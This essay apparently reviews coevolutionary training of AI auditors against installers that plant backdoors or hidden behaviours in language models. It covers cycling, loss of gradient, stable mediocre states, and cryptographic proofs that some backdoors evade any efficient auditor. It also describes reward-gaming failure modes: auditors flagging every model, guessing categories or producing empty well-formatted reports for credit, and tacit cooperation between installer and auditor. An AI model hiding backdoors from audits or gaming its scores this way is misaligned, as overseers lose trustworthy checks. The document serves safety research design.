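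There were 77% fewer of these groups when each new program had to beat the previous ten winners than when it had to beat only the last one. But counting cycles can't replace testing against outside opponents, because even in the runs with the shortest memory, later programs defeated or tied with more of the 317 human-written test programs, none of which they had met in training. These runs could still build on old programs they no longer had to beat, since the search in each round started from all the earlier winners.

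### When to expect cycles

#### Similar and dissimilar competitors

Most of the possible tables of results contain cycles, yet most real competitions produce something close to a ranking. Cebra and Strang (2022), in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, offer an explanation. They describe each competitor by a list of traits and write f(x, y) for the advantage of a competitor with traits x over one with traits y. The game is symmetric, so f(x, y) = −f(y, x). If results change smoothly with the traits, then within a group of similar competitors the advantage is approximately

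f(x, y) ≈ r(x) − r(y) + c(x, y)

where r is a rating that does not depend on the opponent, and c depends on how the two competitors' traits match up. Ratings on their own always give a ranking, so any cycle has to come from c. As the group becomes more alike, differences in rating shrink in proportion to its spread, but c shrinks with the square of the spread. If the two are equally large in one group, the rating differences will be ten times larger than c in a group with a tenth of the spread. Similar competitors therefore tend to form a hierarchy.

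Cebra and Strang (2024) proved in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* that the chance of a ranking without cycles approaches 100% as a population becomes more alike, but only if some small change in traits would still give a competitor an advantage over the rest. Once a population has settled where no small change helps, the rating differences shrink as fast as c does, and cycles can survive if the competitors differ in more than one trait.

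A consistent ranking among similar competitors is also weak evidence of how they will do against different ones. The strongest Go programs rank consistently among themselves, but Cebra and Strang note that other researchers have trained programs that beat superhuman Go programs yet lose to human amateurs. An auditor trained against a series of similar installers could likewise lose to a different kind of installer, even a weak one.

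The theorem does not apply directly to auditing, because an auditor and an installer are different kinds of player. An experimenter could create a symmetric game by putting one of each on a team. Team A's advantage over team B would be the rate at which A's auditor detects B's backdoors, minus the rate at which B's auditor detects A's. But the theorem would still require detection rates to change smoothly with the traits. Adding a few training examples may be a small step for an installer, but replacing conversations with documents, or one kind of hidden behavior with another, is more like a jump.

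#### Keeping different opponents around

Whether a loop cycles also depends on how the two populations are matched against each other. Several researchers have studied this with a simple classification task. A fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of 149 cells, each 0 or 1, setting each cell's new value based only on that cell and its three neighbors on each side. A good rule turns the whole row into 1s if most cells started as 1s, and into 0s if most started as 0s. Researchers can evolve the rules together with the starting rows used to test them, which play the part of the installers.

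Training the two sides against each other often produces a simple cycle. The starting rows contain mostly 0s for a while, so rules that always answer 0 take over. Rows with mostly 1s then spread because those rules get them wrong, and rules that always answer 1 take over. Both kinds of rule are right about half the time on random rows, which is no better than guessing.

Pagie and Hogeweg (2001), in *Information integration and red queen dynamics in coevolutionary optimization*, placed the rules and rows on a grid where they interacted only with their neighbors, and good classifiers evolved. When they mixed the populations across the whole grid and changed nothing else, the rules went back to giving the same answer for every row. In a follow-up study, *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell explain that one type quickly drives out the others in a mixed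 population. On a grid, different types can survive in different places, and this variety keeps the cycle from lasting. But variety doesn't guarantee good results, since earlier runs on a grid had sometimes ended with very diverse populations that performed poorly.

Pagie and Mitchell found advanced rules in 86 of 100 runs when the starting rows evolved too, and in only 2 of 100 when the program generated new random rows in every generation. The evolving rows had developed patterns that simpler rules got wrong, so the rules had to improve. When the researchers let only the proportion of 1s evolve and filled in the rows at random, they found advanced rules in just 23 runs. Those rules were more accurate on random rows, however, averaging 80% compared with 76% for the rules trained on the difficult patterns, which were somewhat more specialized.

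No rule of this type can classify rows of every length perfectly. The task therefore shows that a loop does not have to cycle when there is no perfect strategy.

#### What mathematicians can prove

Per Kristian Lehre and colleagues at the University of Birmingham study games simple enough for them to prove how long coevolution takes. In *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, Lehre (2022) proved that one coevolutionary method can solve a simple two-sided problem in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the problem's size. In other settings, the same method almost certainly needs exponentially many steps. The details of a training method can therefore determine whether it works, even on a simple problem.

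Benford and Lehre then covered a class of turn-based games in *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (2024). The class includes Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. They note that cycling is an especially serious problem in games with intransitive results. Their later paper, *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (2025), concerns a game designed to make forgetting easy. In each of n rounds, a challenger asks one of two questions, and a responder who answers wrongly becomes the challenger. Whoever is the challenger at the end loses.

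A perfect responder needs the right answer to both questions in every round, but each game tests only one of them. If all the challengers in the population ask the same question, players can lose the answer to the other one without affecting their scores. A challenger who asks the neglected question will then do well, which could start a cycle.

Benford and Lehre proved that a coevolutionary method can find a perfect strategy with high probability in roughly n² games, ignoring logarithmic factors. The method has to keep both questions in use while players learn the answers. In their experiments, a small change that preserved variety cut the average number of games needed from about 106,000 to 55,000.

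They also proved that variety alone is not enough, because any evolutionary method that tests players only against random opponents needs exponentially many games. A player who has mastered the last 20 rounds loses to a random opponent at most about once in a million games, because the opponent will almost certainly make a mistake in those rounds. The results therefore give almost no information about how well the player handles earlier rounds. Opponents have to be both varied and good enough to exploit the player's remaining mistakes.

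### What would make auditors cycle

An auditing loop is likely to cycle if the installer can easily change the kind of hidden behavior and each kind requires a different detection method. An AI installer could switch between the behaviors and training methods in *AuditBench* by writing new training data. Changing a detection method may take much more work, as the TrojAI teams found when they moved from images to text. The installer would then be like the robot prey, which usually switched strategies first and left the predators to catch up.

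The camera experiment suggests that the installer's range of options matters too. When the auditor learns to detect one method, an installer with a few crude methods can only switch to another. If the installer can also make one kind of behavior gradually harder to find, the auditor gets a longer series of related problems, and each improvement builds on the last. No auditing experiment has tested this.

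Cycling is less likely when the auditor learns skills that help against every installer, because it has no reason to drop them when the installer changes. Nolfi and Floreano tested a similar idea with their original robots, without the extra camera, in five arenas with different shapes and obstacles. Avoiding walls is useful whatever the opponent does, so a sudden switch that sacrifices this skill is less likely to help. Performance rose significantly over the generations in some repetitions, but the average rose only slightly, and only in the first 20 generations.

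For an auditor, such skills might include knowing when to use a tool and when to distrust a confession. The agent in *AuditBench* was often poor at both, and practice with one kind of hidden behavior might improve these skills for other kinds. Recognizing clean models is also useful against every installer, provided the experimenter decides how many models are clean. If the installer could decide, the loop might repeat the cycle from the classification task. The auditor would learn to flag every model while most had hidden behaviors, then to flag none once most were clean.

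An auditor might also avoid cycling by choosing its method during the audit. Nolfi and Floreano suggested, without testing it in these experiments, that an opponent would gain less by suddenly switching strategies if the robots it faced could adapt during their lifetime. AI auditors can already do something like this, since they read a model's replies before deciding what to try next. In the invented example, an auditor could use A3's method if it noticed signs of B3, or A1's if it noticed signs of B1. It would still have to retain all three methods through training, even though it practices only one against the current installer.

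## Loss of gradient when one side always wins

An auditor can stop improving even if it keeps all its old skills. Training reinforces whatever scored higher, so it only works when scores differ. If every version of the auditor fails on every model, a version that nearly found the hidden behavior gets the same zero as one that never came close. This is *loss of gradient*, which many researchers call *disengagement*.

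When one side always wins in simulated evolution, all members of each population get the same score, so selection becomes random. Mutations continue, and since most are harmful, the losing side gets worse. The winning side drifts as well.

Cartlidge explains how ordinary selection leads to this state. Suppose most installers already escape every auditor, and only the better auditors catch the remaining few. Those few are the only installers whose results show which auditors are better. But they score lowest among the installers, so they leave few offspring, and the next generation contains even fewer of them.

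The risk is greatest when the task is easier for one side. Early in a simulated predator-prey run, escaping is usually easier than catching. An installer may have a similar early advantage, because it needs only one behavior that the auditor overlooks.

Training can also go wrong when the auditor always wins. Cartlidge gives the example of sorting networks that become perfect, so that every test list scores zero. The lists then drift, which probably makes them easier to sort, and flawed networks begin to pass too. Similarly, an auditor with a perfect record could lose skills if training continued against an installer that had stopped learning.

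### The numbers game

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) reduces coevolution to a comparison of numbers. In the simplest version of the game, each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, its value is the number of ones, and the higher value wins. Evolution would easily reach 100 if it could use the values as scores, but it has only the results of contests. The researcher can look at the values to see whether the players are really improving.

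Cartlidge played this game with two populations of 25, called hosts and parasites after Hillis's experiment. All strings started as zeros, and each player met five random opponents per generation. A mutated digit became a one with a probability of 50% in hosts and either 75% or 90% in parasites, depending on the run. Without selection, the hosts would drift to about 50 ones and the parasites to about 75 or 90. The parasites are like installers with a built-in advantage.

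In a typical run with the 75% bias, the hosts came close to 100 ones within 150 generations. The parasites then began to win every contest, and both populations fell back toward the values that mutation alone would produce. They recovered after about 25 generations, but contests were one-sided again from about generation 250 to 500. Each recovery depended on chance mutations that closed the gap between the populations. With the 90% bias, contests became one-sided within 50 generations and stayed that way.

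Cartlidge also tested hosts against random opponents that did not evolve. Most were too easy or too hard to show which hosts were better, but a few were not, and the hosts settled at about 60 ones. Hosts facing coevolved parasites drifted to 50 when the parasites were unbeatable and reached about 90 when the parasites stayed beatable. A fixed, varied collection of models could therefore train an auditor better than an installer it can no longer beat.

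### Groups with nothing to compare

The same problem affects GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the group has no effect on training.

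For an auditor, a group would be K separate audits of the same model. If each audit succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the group carries no signal is

p^K + (1 − p)^K

The first term is the probability that all the audits succeed, and the second is the probability that they all fail. With p = 0.02 and K = 16, the first is negligible and the second is 0.98^16, or about 72%. The table gives the share of groups without a signal for several success rates.

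| Success rate | 8 audits | 16 audits | 64 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5%** | 96% | 92% | 73% |
| **2%** | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| **10%** | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| **50%** | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so an auditor that succeeds 98% of the time wastes as many groups as one that succeeds 2% of the time. Larger groups help, but they take more compute because each attempt is a complete audit.

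*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small language model that initially solved only 0.08% of school mathematics problems. At that rate, all eight attempts in a group would fail 99.4% of the time. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups provide a training signal. *DRIFT* (2026) sets 80% as the minimum share of groups that must provide a signal, and concludes that tasks are reliably useful when the success rate is between about 18% and 82%.

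Groups with mixed results also change the model by different amounts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when k of K attempts succeed, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(K − k))/K. For 16 attempts, this expression equals 0.50 when half succeed and 0.24 when one does. A single success therefore produces an update about half the maximum size, and the main difficulty is getting that first success.

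An auditor's tools can greatly change the share of groups that give no training signal. For the *AuditBench* model that was skeptical of AI regulation, a success rate of 1 in 16 with chat alone would leave about 36% of groups of 16 without a signal, while a rate of 14 in 16 with an activation oracle would leave about 12%.

In reinforcement learning, a group without a signal leaves the auditor roughly unchanged, whereas in evolution the auditor can drift. But reinforcement learning can still make a losing auditor worse, because the training loop also contains clean models. If the auditor gets credit only for describing a hidden behavior correctly and never does, its score depends entirely on how often it raises false alarms. Training would then teach it to call every model clean, which makes a lucky discovery even less likely.

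### Rewarding the installer for losing sometimes

Cartlidge's remedy is *reduced virulence*, which gives the strongest parasites less than the full reward. The idea comes from biology, where a parasite that kills its hosts too quickly may have little chance to spread. The myxoma virus killed more than 99% of infected rabbits when it reached Australia in 1950, but milder strains later took over. In Cartlidge's version, a parasite's reward is

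f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where x is its number of wins divided by that of the most successful parasite in the same generation. The experimenter sets λ between 0.5 and 1, and the reward is highest when x equals λ. With λ = 1, more wins always bring more reward. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one gets a reward of 1, and the best one gets 0.89. With λ = 0.5, the best one gets nothing.

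In typical runs of the numbers game with λ = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed in contact throughout, even when 90% of parasite mutations produced a one. Both populations ended up with more ones than drift alone would have produced.

Changing λ after contact was lost did not help, because parasites that all win every time get equal rewards at any λ. In 30 runs that started with the populations apart, they took the same time to make first contact at every λ, which affected only what happened afterwards. With λ = 1, a parasite that lost a contest left few offspring, so the populations tended to separate again at once, while a lower λ drew them together.

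Players also learn less from opponents with reduced virulence. To measure this effect, Cartlidge kept the players in contact by having a single population compete against itself. After 600 generations the players averaged 99.1 ones with λ = 1, 94.8 with λ = 0.75 and only 75.1 with λ = 0.5. The average returned to about 99 with a λ that rose when scores were varied and fell when they were not.

The method also worked on sorting networks for 13 items, which are a harder test. Both lower settings of λ did significantly better than ordinary coevolution, especially in small populations. When Cartlidge paired networks and test lists from anywhere on the grid, ordinary coevolution did not significantly beat random tests until each population had 100 members. The advantage of reduced virulence shrank as the populations grew. This fits the explanation, because one side is less likely to win every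 contest when populations are larger. Adjusting λ during the run did no better than keeping it low.

The experimenter could give the installer its highest reward for models that escape most audits but not all. The reward would have to apply to each model separately. Otherwise an installer with a target of escaping 75% of audits could meet it by producing three models that escape every audit and one that always gets caught. All audits of the same model would then have the same result, so the auditor would learn nothing from them.

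Restraining the installer also probably makes the auditor's measured detection rate too optimistic, because a real attacker has no reason to hold back.

### Partial credit

Miconi and Channon encountered loss of gradient with simulated creatures that competed for a box. Their algorithm removed a creature after a fixed number of defeats. When they first used it with two populations, one learned to reach the box while the other was still clumsy. Every creature in the weaker population then lost every contest, so the algorithm removed good and bad ones alike.

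Miconi and Channon solved this by having two creatures from the same population face the same opponent in turn, and counting the one with the better score as the winner. The score depended on how close each competitor was to the box at the end, so one losing creature could still score better than another. Graded scores alone were not enough, because the original version had them too but used them only to decide which of the two opponents had won. They used most results twice, so each comparison needed only one new contest.

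Miconi and Channon report that this eliminated loss of gradient in tasks with continuous scores, but their creatures were not consistently better than those from an older algorithm by Karl Sims. Their algorithm won easily in the first experiments. After they made selection harsher in both algorithms, Sims's produced good designs much faster, although the two were about equal by the end. Sims's algorithm already compared creatures against a common opponent, so these results don't show how much that comparison contributed.

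GRPO also compares attempts at the same task, and a score that records only whether the auditor found the hidden behavior doesn't distinguish between partial successes and complete failures. The experimenter could give partial credit, for example 1 point for describing the behavior fully and 0.25 for naming the right kind, such as political bias. An auditor that fully succeeds in only 2% of audits might name the right kind in 20%. With 16 audits per group, about 97% of groups would then contain at least one report that earned credit, compared with 28% without partial credit.

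An auditor can also collect partial credit without investigating anything. Suppose 40% of the hidden behaviors are political biases, and an auditor earns 0.25 points for naming the right category and 1 point for finding the exact behavior. On models with a hidden behavior, an auditor that always reports "political bias" averages 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 points. One that finds the exact behavior 2% of the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 0.02, so training would favor guessing. Once every attempt makes the same guess, all the attempts in a group get the same score, and the gradient is lost again.

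Credit for a report's form would be even easier to exploit. The model in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* produced replies in the requested format 62.6% of the time when only 0.08% were correct. An auditor could similarly learn to write well-organized reports with no real findings. It could also collect points with vague descriptions or long lists of guesses.

The experimenter can deduct points for wrong guesses so that the auditor gains nothing on average by always making the same guess. In the example, guessing "political bias" could earn 0.15 points when right and lose 0.10 when wrong, which averages zero if 40% of the behaviors are of that kind. The experimenter would have to adjust these numbers whenever the installer changed its mix of behaviors. The final test should count only full descriptions, whatever the auditor earns during training.

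### Models that tell auditors apart

Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack proposed selecting opponents directly for how well they distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. An installer could then earn a reward of p(1 − p) for each model, where p is the share of audits that succeed. The reward is highest when half the audits succeed and zero when all or none do. Cartlidge preferred reduced virulence because it usually needs less computation and lets the experimenter adjust λ to the task.

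Estimating p takes many audits. If the true success rate is 2%, a batch of 16 audits will contain at least one success 28% of the time, and the model will then look more informative than it is. Selecting for spread also discards the models that no auditor can handle yet, though these may be the most important ones to learn from. Miconi and Channon mention work by Josh Bongard that saved tests that were too hard and reused them later. An auditing loop could do the same with models whose backdoors every audit missed, and use older, easier installers in the meantime.

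Ficici and Pollack also devised the "friendly competitor", an opponent rewarded for beating one population and losing to another. For auditing, the second population could be auditors who are allowed to see the training data. The installer would get the highest reward for a model that these auditors can solve and the ordinary ones cannot. Such models are hard, but the experimenter knows they can be solved. This method requires a second set of auditors, whose methods may depend on information that the ordinary ones will never have.

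Hugues Juillé and Pollack applied a related idea to the same task as Pagie and Mitchell, evolving rules that classify rows of 0s and 1s. In a later version of their method, a row scored nothing if the rule classified it correctly. If the rule got it wrong, the row scored more the further its share of 1s was from half, so the highest-scoring rows were the easiest ones that the rule still misclassified. This worked well, but only because the researchers knew in advance what made a row easy. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how hard a hidden behavior is to find.

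### When no auditor can win

These remedies assume that the auditor could win if training gave it enough help. Cryptographers have proved that for some backdoors this isn't true.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The paper's results concern efficient auditors, whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

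If the auditor can only send inputs and read the answers, any classifier can have a backdoor of this kind, and no efficient auditor without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

An auditor with full access to the weights and training data can fail too, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for particular training methods and for networks with one hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some that underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because neural networks are usually trained much further, and it was an open question whether these backdoors could survive that. *Statistically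 Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors in deep networks that remain statistically undetectable even to someone with full access.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* whether a defender could at least recognize the trigger when it appears. They define a game for functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
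2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that answers differently on the trigger but on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small enough compared with 1/d, where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best possible error rate is roughly proportional to d × ε. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, d × ε is 0.001.

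The defender learns a fresh function from samples of the suspect one and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. A small sample will probably miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the fresh function tends to give the original answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

The full version of this defense takes too long to run in practice. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defense exists whenever the functions are efficiently learnable from examples. But if one-way functions exist and programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell how they work, no efficient defense works for small computer circuits in general, and an efficient defender would do hardly better than chance.

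Some simpler systems, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to sit at the end of an abnormally long series. If inputs are uniformly random and the tree is not too large, a defender can detect the trigger by counting the questions. This defense requires seeing how the tree reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues hoped to find similar defenses for other systems but had few examples.

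#### What this means for trained installers

The proofs show that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that training an installer would produce one. In the auditing games with language models, the installers mostly chose training examples, and ordinary training set the weights. Christiano and colleagues think such training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. An installer that could set the weights directly would have more freedom, so whether the theoretical limits are relevant to the loop depends partly on what the experimenter lets the installer do.

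Many hidden behaviors are also outside these results, because the proofs concern backdoors whose triggers are extremely rare in normal use. A model that favors one drug company, for example, does so in response to ordinary medical questions, so an auditor can find inputs on which it differs from a clean model.

The positive results are also limited because the defender's guarantee depends on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas a real attacker can choose one. Christiano and colleagues note that undetectable backdoors would be too easy to insert if the attacker could choose the trigger.

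An auditor gets the same score in a training loop whether the backdoor is impossible to find or too hard to find for now. Giving the auditor more information is one way to investigate. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might reveal a trigger that is hidden in the finished model, and they show that their undetectable backdoor would be easy to find for a defender who had the secret used to build it. If an auditor with access to the training process succeeds where the ordinary auditor always fails, the backdoor is detectable in principle, but the ordinary auditor may lack the information it needs.

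## Stable states in which both sides stay mediocre

Training can also stall when neither side always wins and scores still differ between attempts. In a *mediocre stable state*, the auditor and the installer could both be much better at their task, but any small change either one makes lowers its own score, so both stay as they are. This differs from cycling, in which both sides keep changing without lasting gain, and from a loss of gradient, in which equal scores leave them to drift.

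Two sides can't both raise their scores in a zero-sum game, so "better" has to mean better against opponents from outside the training loop. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* that a key difficulty of coevolution is avoiding both the collapse of one side and a stable equilibrium in which both stop innovating. They cite Ficici and Pollack (1998) on this problem.

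### Heads specialists and tails specialists

Cartlidge produced a mediocre stable state in a simple coin-toss game. It has two populations of 50, again called hosts and parasites, and every player is a string of 100 letters, each H or T. In a contest, the parasite tosses a coin whose bias depends on its own string:

P(heads) = ½ × [1 + tanh((x − 50)/7)]

where x is the number of Hs. With 50 Hs the coin is fair, and with 57 it lands heads about 88% of the time. After heads, the host gets a match at every position where both strings have an H. After tails, only shared Ts count. The host wins with at least 30 matches, and otherwise the parasite wins.

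Against a parasite with 50 Hs, a host of all Hs always wins after heads and always loses after tails. To win either way, a host would have to share 30 of the parasite's Hs and 30 of its Ts, but a random mixed string shares only about 25 of each.

Cartlidge switched two features on and off. The first, reduced virulence, limits rewards for the strongest parasites and was set at λ = 0.5. The second, *resource sharing*, rewards diversity. Each opponent is worth one point, split among all the players that beat it, so a player gains most from beating opponents that few others can beat.

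| | Without resource sharing | With resource sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **Full virulence** | Hosts cycle between mostly H and mostly T | Hosts split into H and T specialists and stay that way |
| **Reduced virulence** | Hosts become generalists | Hosts split at first, then become generalists |

With resource sharing alone, the hosts split into two groups almost at once, and the parasites settled near 50 Hs. Both sides then won about half their contests, as they would have if every host were a good generalist, so the problem was not visible in the scores.

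The specialists could not easily become generalists by small steps. A host with 60 Hs in random positions would get about 30 matches after heads and 20 after tails. It would lose many of the contests that a pure H specialist wins and still win almost none of the others.

Reduced virulence ended the stalemate because parasites were no longer rewarded for winning as often as possible. They became easier to match, which let hosts cover both results. Cartlidge had designed this remedy for loss of gradient and knew of no technique specifically for mediocre stable states. The evidence for each condition is a typical run, which shows what can happen more clearly than how often it happens.

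Between them, the two groups of hosts could handle either result. An experimenter could likewise have several specialist auditors examine every model, but their false alarms would add up. If ten auditors each independently flagged 1% of clean models, together they would flag almost 10%.

### Why backgammon may be an exception

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro reported a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Programs that taught themselves other games had usually developed narrow strategies that did poorly against experts. To test whether Tesauro's learning algorithm explained his program's success, Pollack and Blair tried a much cruder one in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998).

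They started with a champion, a neural network whose 3,980 weights were all zero. In each generation, the champion played a challenger, a slightly mutated copy of itself. If the challenger won at least three of four games, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way toward the challenger's. Later in the run, challengers had to win five of six games, then seven of eight, to reduce the role of luck. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts.

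Pollack and Blair define mediocre stable states as Nash equilibria of what they call the *meta-game of learning*, in which a teacher tries to expose a student's weaknesses and the student tries to avoid correction. When two players teach each other, the student can avoid correction by improving, but also by playing for draws, keeping to one style of game, or taking turns with the opponent to lose on purpose. Pollack and Blair suggest that schools have such states too, for example when a teacher avoids hard questions and the students give the teacher good evaluations in return.

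Backgammon makes such arrangements difficult. It has no draws, the dice take players into unfamiliar positions, and a bad opening rarely guarantees the opponent a win. When the final champion played itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the two sides' pieces could still get in each other's way.

This explanation remains a hypothesis, because Pollack and Blair did not compare backgammon with a version that lacked these features. The method was also fragile, since only one of ten repetitions with the original schedule produced a competitive player, although all ten did once the schedule depended on how often challengers won. Tesauro (1998) showed in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* that the 1992 networks did substantially better against PUBEVAL, so the learning algorithm mattered, even if a crude one could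 make considerable progress.

### How an auditing loop could get stuck

No published auditing experiment has run long enough to show a mediocre stable state. The following examples, with invented numbers, show how one could arise.

#### Flagging every model

Suppose 90% of the models in the loop have a hidden behavior and the auditor gets a point for each correct verdict. An auditor that flags every model is right 90% of the time. One that investigates, with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, is right only 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 72% of the time. Training would favor the auditor that does no work. (Blanket refusal is a similar shortcut for a chat model that trains against attackers.)

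An auditor that flags every model can't easily move away from that policy in small steps. Clearing a model raises the auditor's expected score only if the model is more likely to be clean than not. When nine in ten models have a hidden behavior, the auditor needs evidence that is more than nine times as likely to come from a clean model as from one with a hidden behavior. Early in training, it will rarely have such evidence.

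Adding clean models removes the advantage of flagging everything. If half the models are clean, an auditor that flags everything is right 50% of the time, while the auditor that investigates is right 80% of the time. Even weak evidence that a model is clean is now worth acting on.

The experimenter can also penalize false alarms. If a correct alarm earns one point and a false alarm costs c points, an auditor that flags everything averages

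p − (1 − p)c

where p is the share of models with a hidden behavior. This is zero when c = p/(1 − p), or 1 point at p = 50% and 9 points at p = 90%. With half the models clean and a penalty of 1, the investigating auditor averages 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 points. A penalty of 9 would also work when only 10% are clean, but the auditor's score would then depend heavily on a few models. It is safer to add clean ones.

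A fixed share of 50% has a drawback too, because the auditor may learn to raise the alarm on weak evidence, which would produce mostly false alarms where hidden behaviors are rare. The experimenter could vary the share from batch to batch and tell the auditor each batch's share, so that the auditor learns to demand stronger evidence when the share is low.

#### Repeating one family of behaviors

An installer might keep planting the same narrow family of behaviors, such as political biases instilled by training on documents, while the auditor learns to look only for those. Attackers in language model training can similarly converge on one style of attack.

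Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, describe a feedback loop behind this kind of narrowing. A player that is good at one style of game gains by steering games toward it, and the more such games it plays, the more useful the specialty becomes. Competition normally counteracts this because the opponent also learns the style, which reduces the player's advantage. But if both players can steer, they may reinforce each other's specialty strongly enough to outweigh this effect.

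In an auditing loop, only the installer chooses the behavior, so an auditor that specializes gives the installer an incentive to try something else. The loop can still get stuck if switching lowers the installer's score at first. Suppose the installer's document-trained models escape 40% of audits. Its first conversation-trained models escape only 20%, because many don't acquire the intended behavior and the experimenter counts those as losses. With practice the figure would reach 80%, but the early drop sends the installer back to documents. The auditor then faces only document-trained models and gets no training in catching conversation-trained ones.

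The experimenter could choose the family of behaviors and the training method at random for each model. This would force variety, as the dice do in backgammon, but only among families the experimenter had thought of.

Rewarding variety could produce new families, but the coin-toss game shows that such rewards can also create a mediocre stable state. Resource sharing let each host do well with half the necessary skills. An auditor with a similar reward might specialize in whatever the other auditors neglect. Rewarding only the installer for variety seems safer, as long as every auditor must face the full range. Cartlidge's experiment does not settle this, because it applied resource sharing to both populations.

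Anne and colleagues protect diversity in another way. Their algorithm improves one side of a simulated battle at a time against 100 opponents from the other side. For each opponent, it keeps up to 25 solutions that behave differently. A new solution can replace an old one if it is sufficiently different or if it outperforms the one it most resembles. The algorithm then groups the surviving solutions by behavior and takes one from each group to form the next set of opponents.

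The result sometimes resembled an arms race. A version that selected only for quality was one of the two worst performers, which suggests that diversity helped, but Anne and colleagues ran each version only three times. Unlike resource sharing, the method tests solutions against deliberately varied opponents. Using it in an auditing loop would require a way to measure how different two hidden behaviors are.

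#### Tacit cooperation

Two sides can also settle into helping each other without agreeing to. Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess players that lose on purpose whenever they play black, so that everyone wins half their games.

Chess is zero-sum, so a player who began winning as black would gain at the others' expense. The arrangement can last only if small changes in play aren't enough to win as black, for example because nobody has learned to play black well. When the score is strictly zero-sum, no outcome is better than another for both the auditor and the installer, so they have no reason to cooperate.

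Added rewards can change that. An installer could escape every audit by planting behaviors that don't work, so an experimenter might give it a bonus for each valid model, meaning one in which a separate check confirms that the planted behavior works. Suppose the installer gets one point for each escape and another for each valid model.

| | Escapes | Valid | Installer's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
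| **Obvious behavior** | 10% | 95% | 1.05 |
| **Subtle behavior** | 80% | 20% | 1.00 |

With its bonus, the installer scores slightly higher by planting obvious behaviors, which the auditor nearly always catches, than by planting the subtle ones it would otherwise choose. If the auditor gets a bonus for clearly written reports, it gains too, because obvious behaviors are easy to describe. Both sides score well, and neither gets better at the hard cases.

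The experimenter can fix this by making validity an entry requirement instead of a bonus. Models that fail the check are discarded and the installer replaces them, while the rest are scored only on the result of the audit. If valid subtle behaviors escape even 30% of audits, the installer will now score higher with them than with obvious ones. This requires extra training, since an installer with a 20% pass rate needs five attempts on average for each usable model.

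Cartlidge also mentions the trenches of the First World War, where opposing troops avoided killing each other until their officers rotated them regularly and ordered raids. Rotating installers among auditors might break up habits that depend on a particular partner. Rotation would not help with the bonuses above, because every pair would still have the same incentive.

### What would count as solved

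Whether an auditor is mediocre depends on what the experimenter wants from it. *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, 2013) takes up Ficici's argument that a problem is incomplete without a *solution concept*, a formal definition of which candidates count as solutions. An algorithm then has to search for candidates that meet that definition. The following invented detection rates show why the choice of solution concept matters.

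| | Current installer | Installer 2 | Installer 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor X** | 95% | 40% | 15% | 50% | 15% |
| **Auditor Y** | 70% | 90% | 35% | 65% | 35% |
| **Auditor Z** | 60% | 55% | 50% | 55% | 50% |

Auditor X is best for detecting the current installer, Y for average performance, and Z for worst-case performance. The averages depend on how common each installer is. If 70% of real attackers resembled installer 3 and the rest were split evenly among the other installers, Z would average about 52% and Y about 49%.

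Other solution concepts, such as a Nash equilibrium, may select more than one auditor. A *Pareto* concept keeps every auditor unless another does at least as well against all installers and better against at least one. Here, that means keeping all three. Similarly, the *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* for rock-paper-scissors contains all three moves. Keeping several candidates preserves useful skills, but as Cartlidge points out, the set may become very large, and it is not obvious which member to use when.

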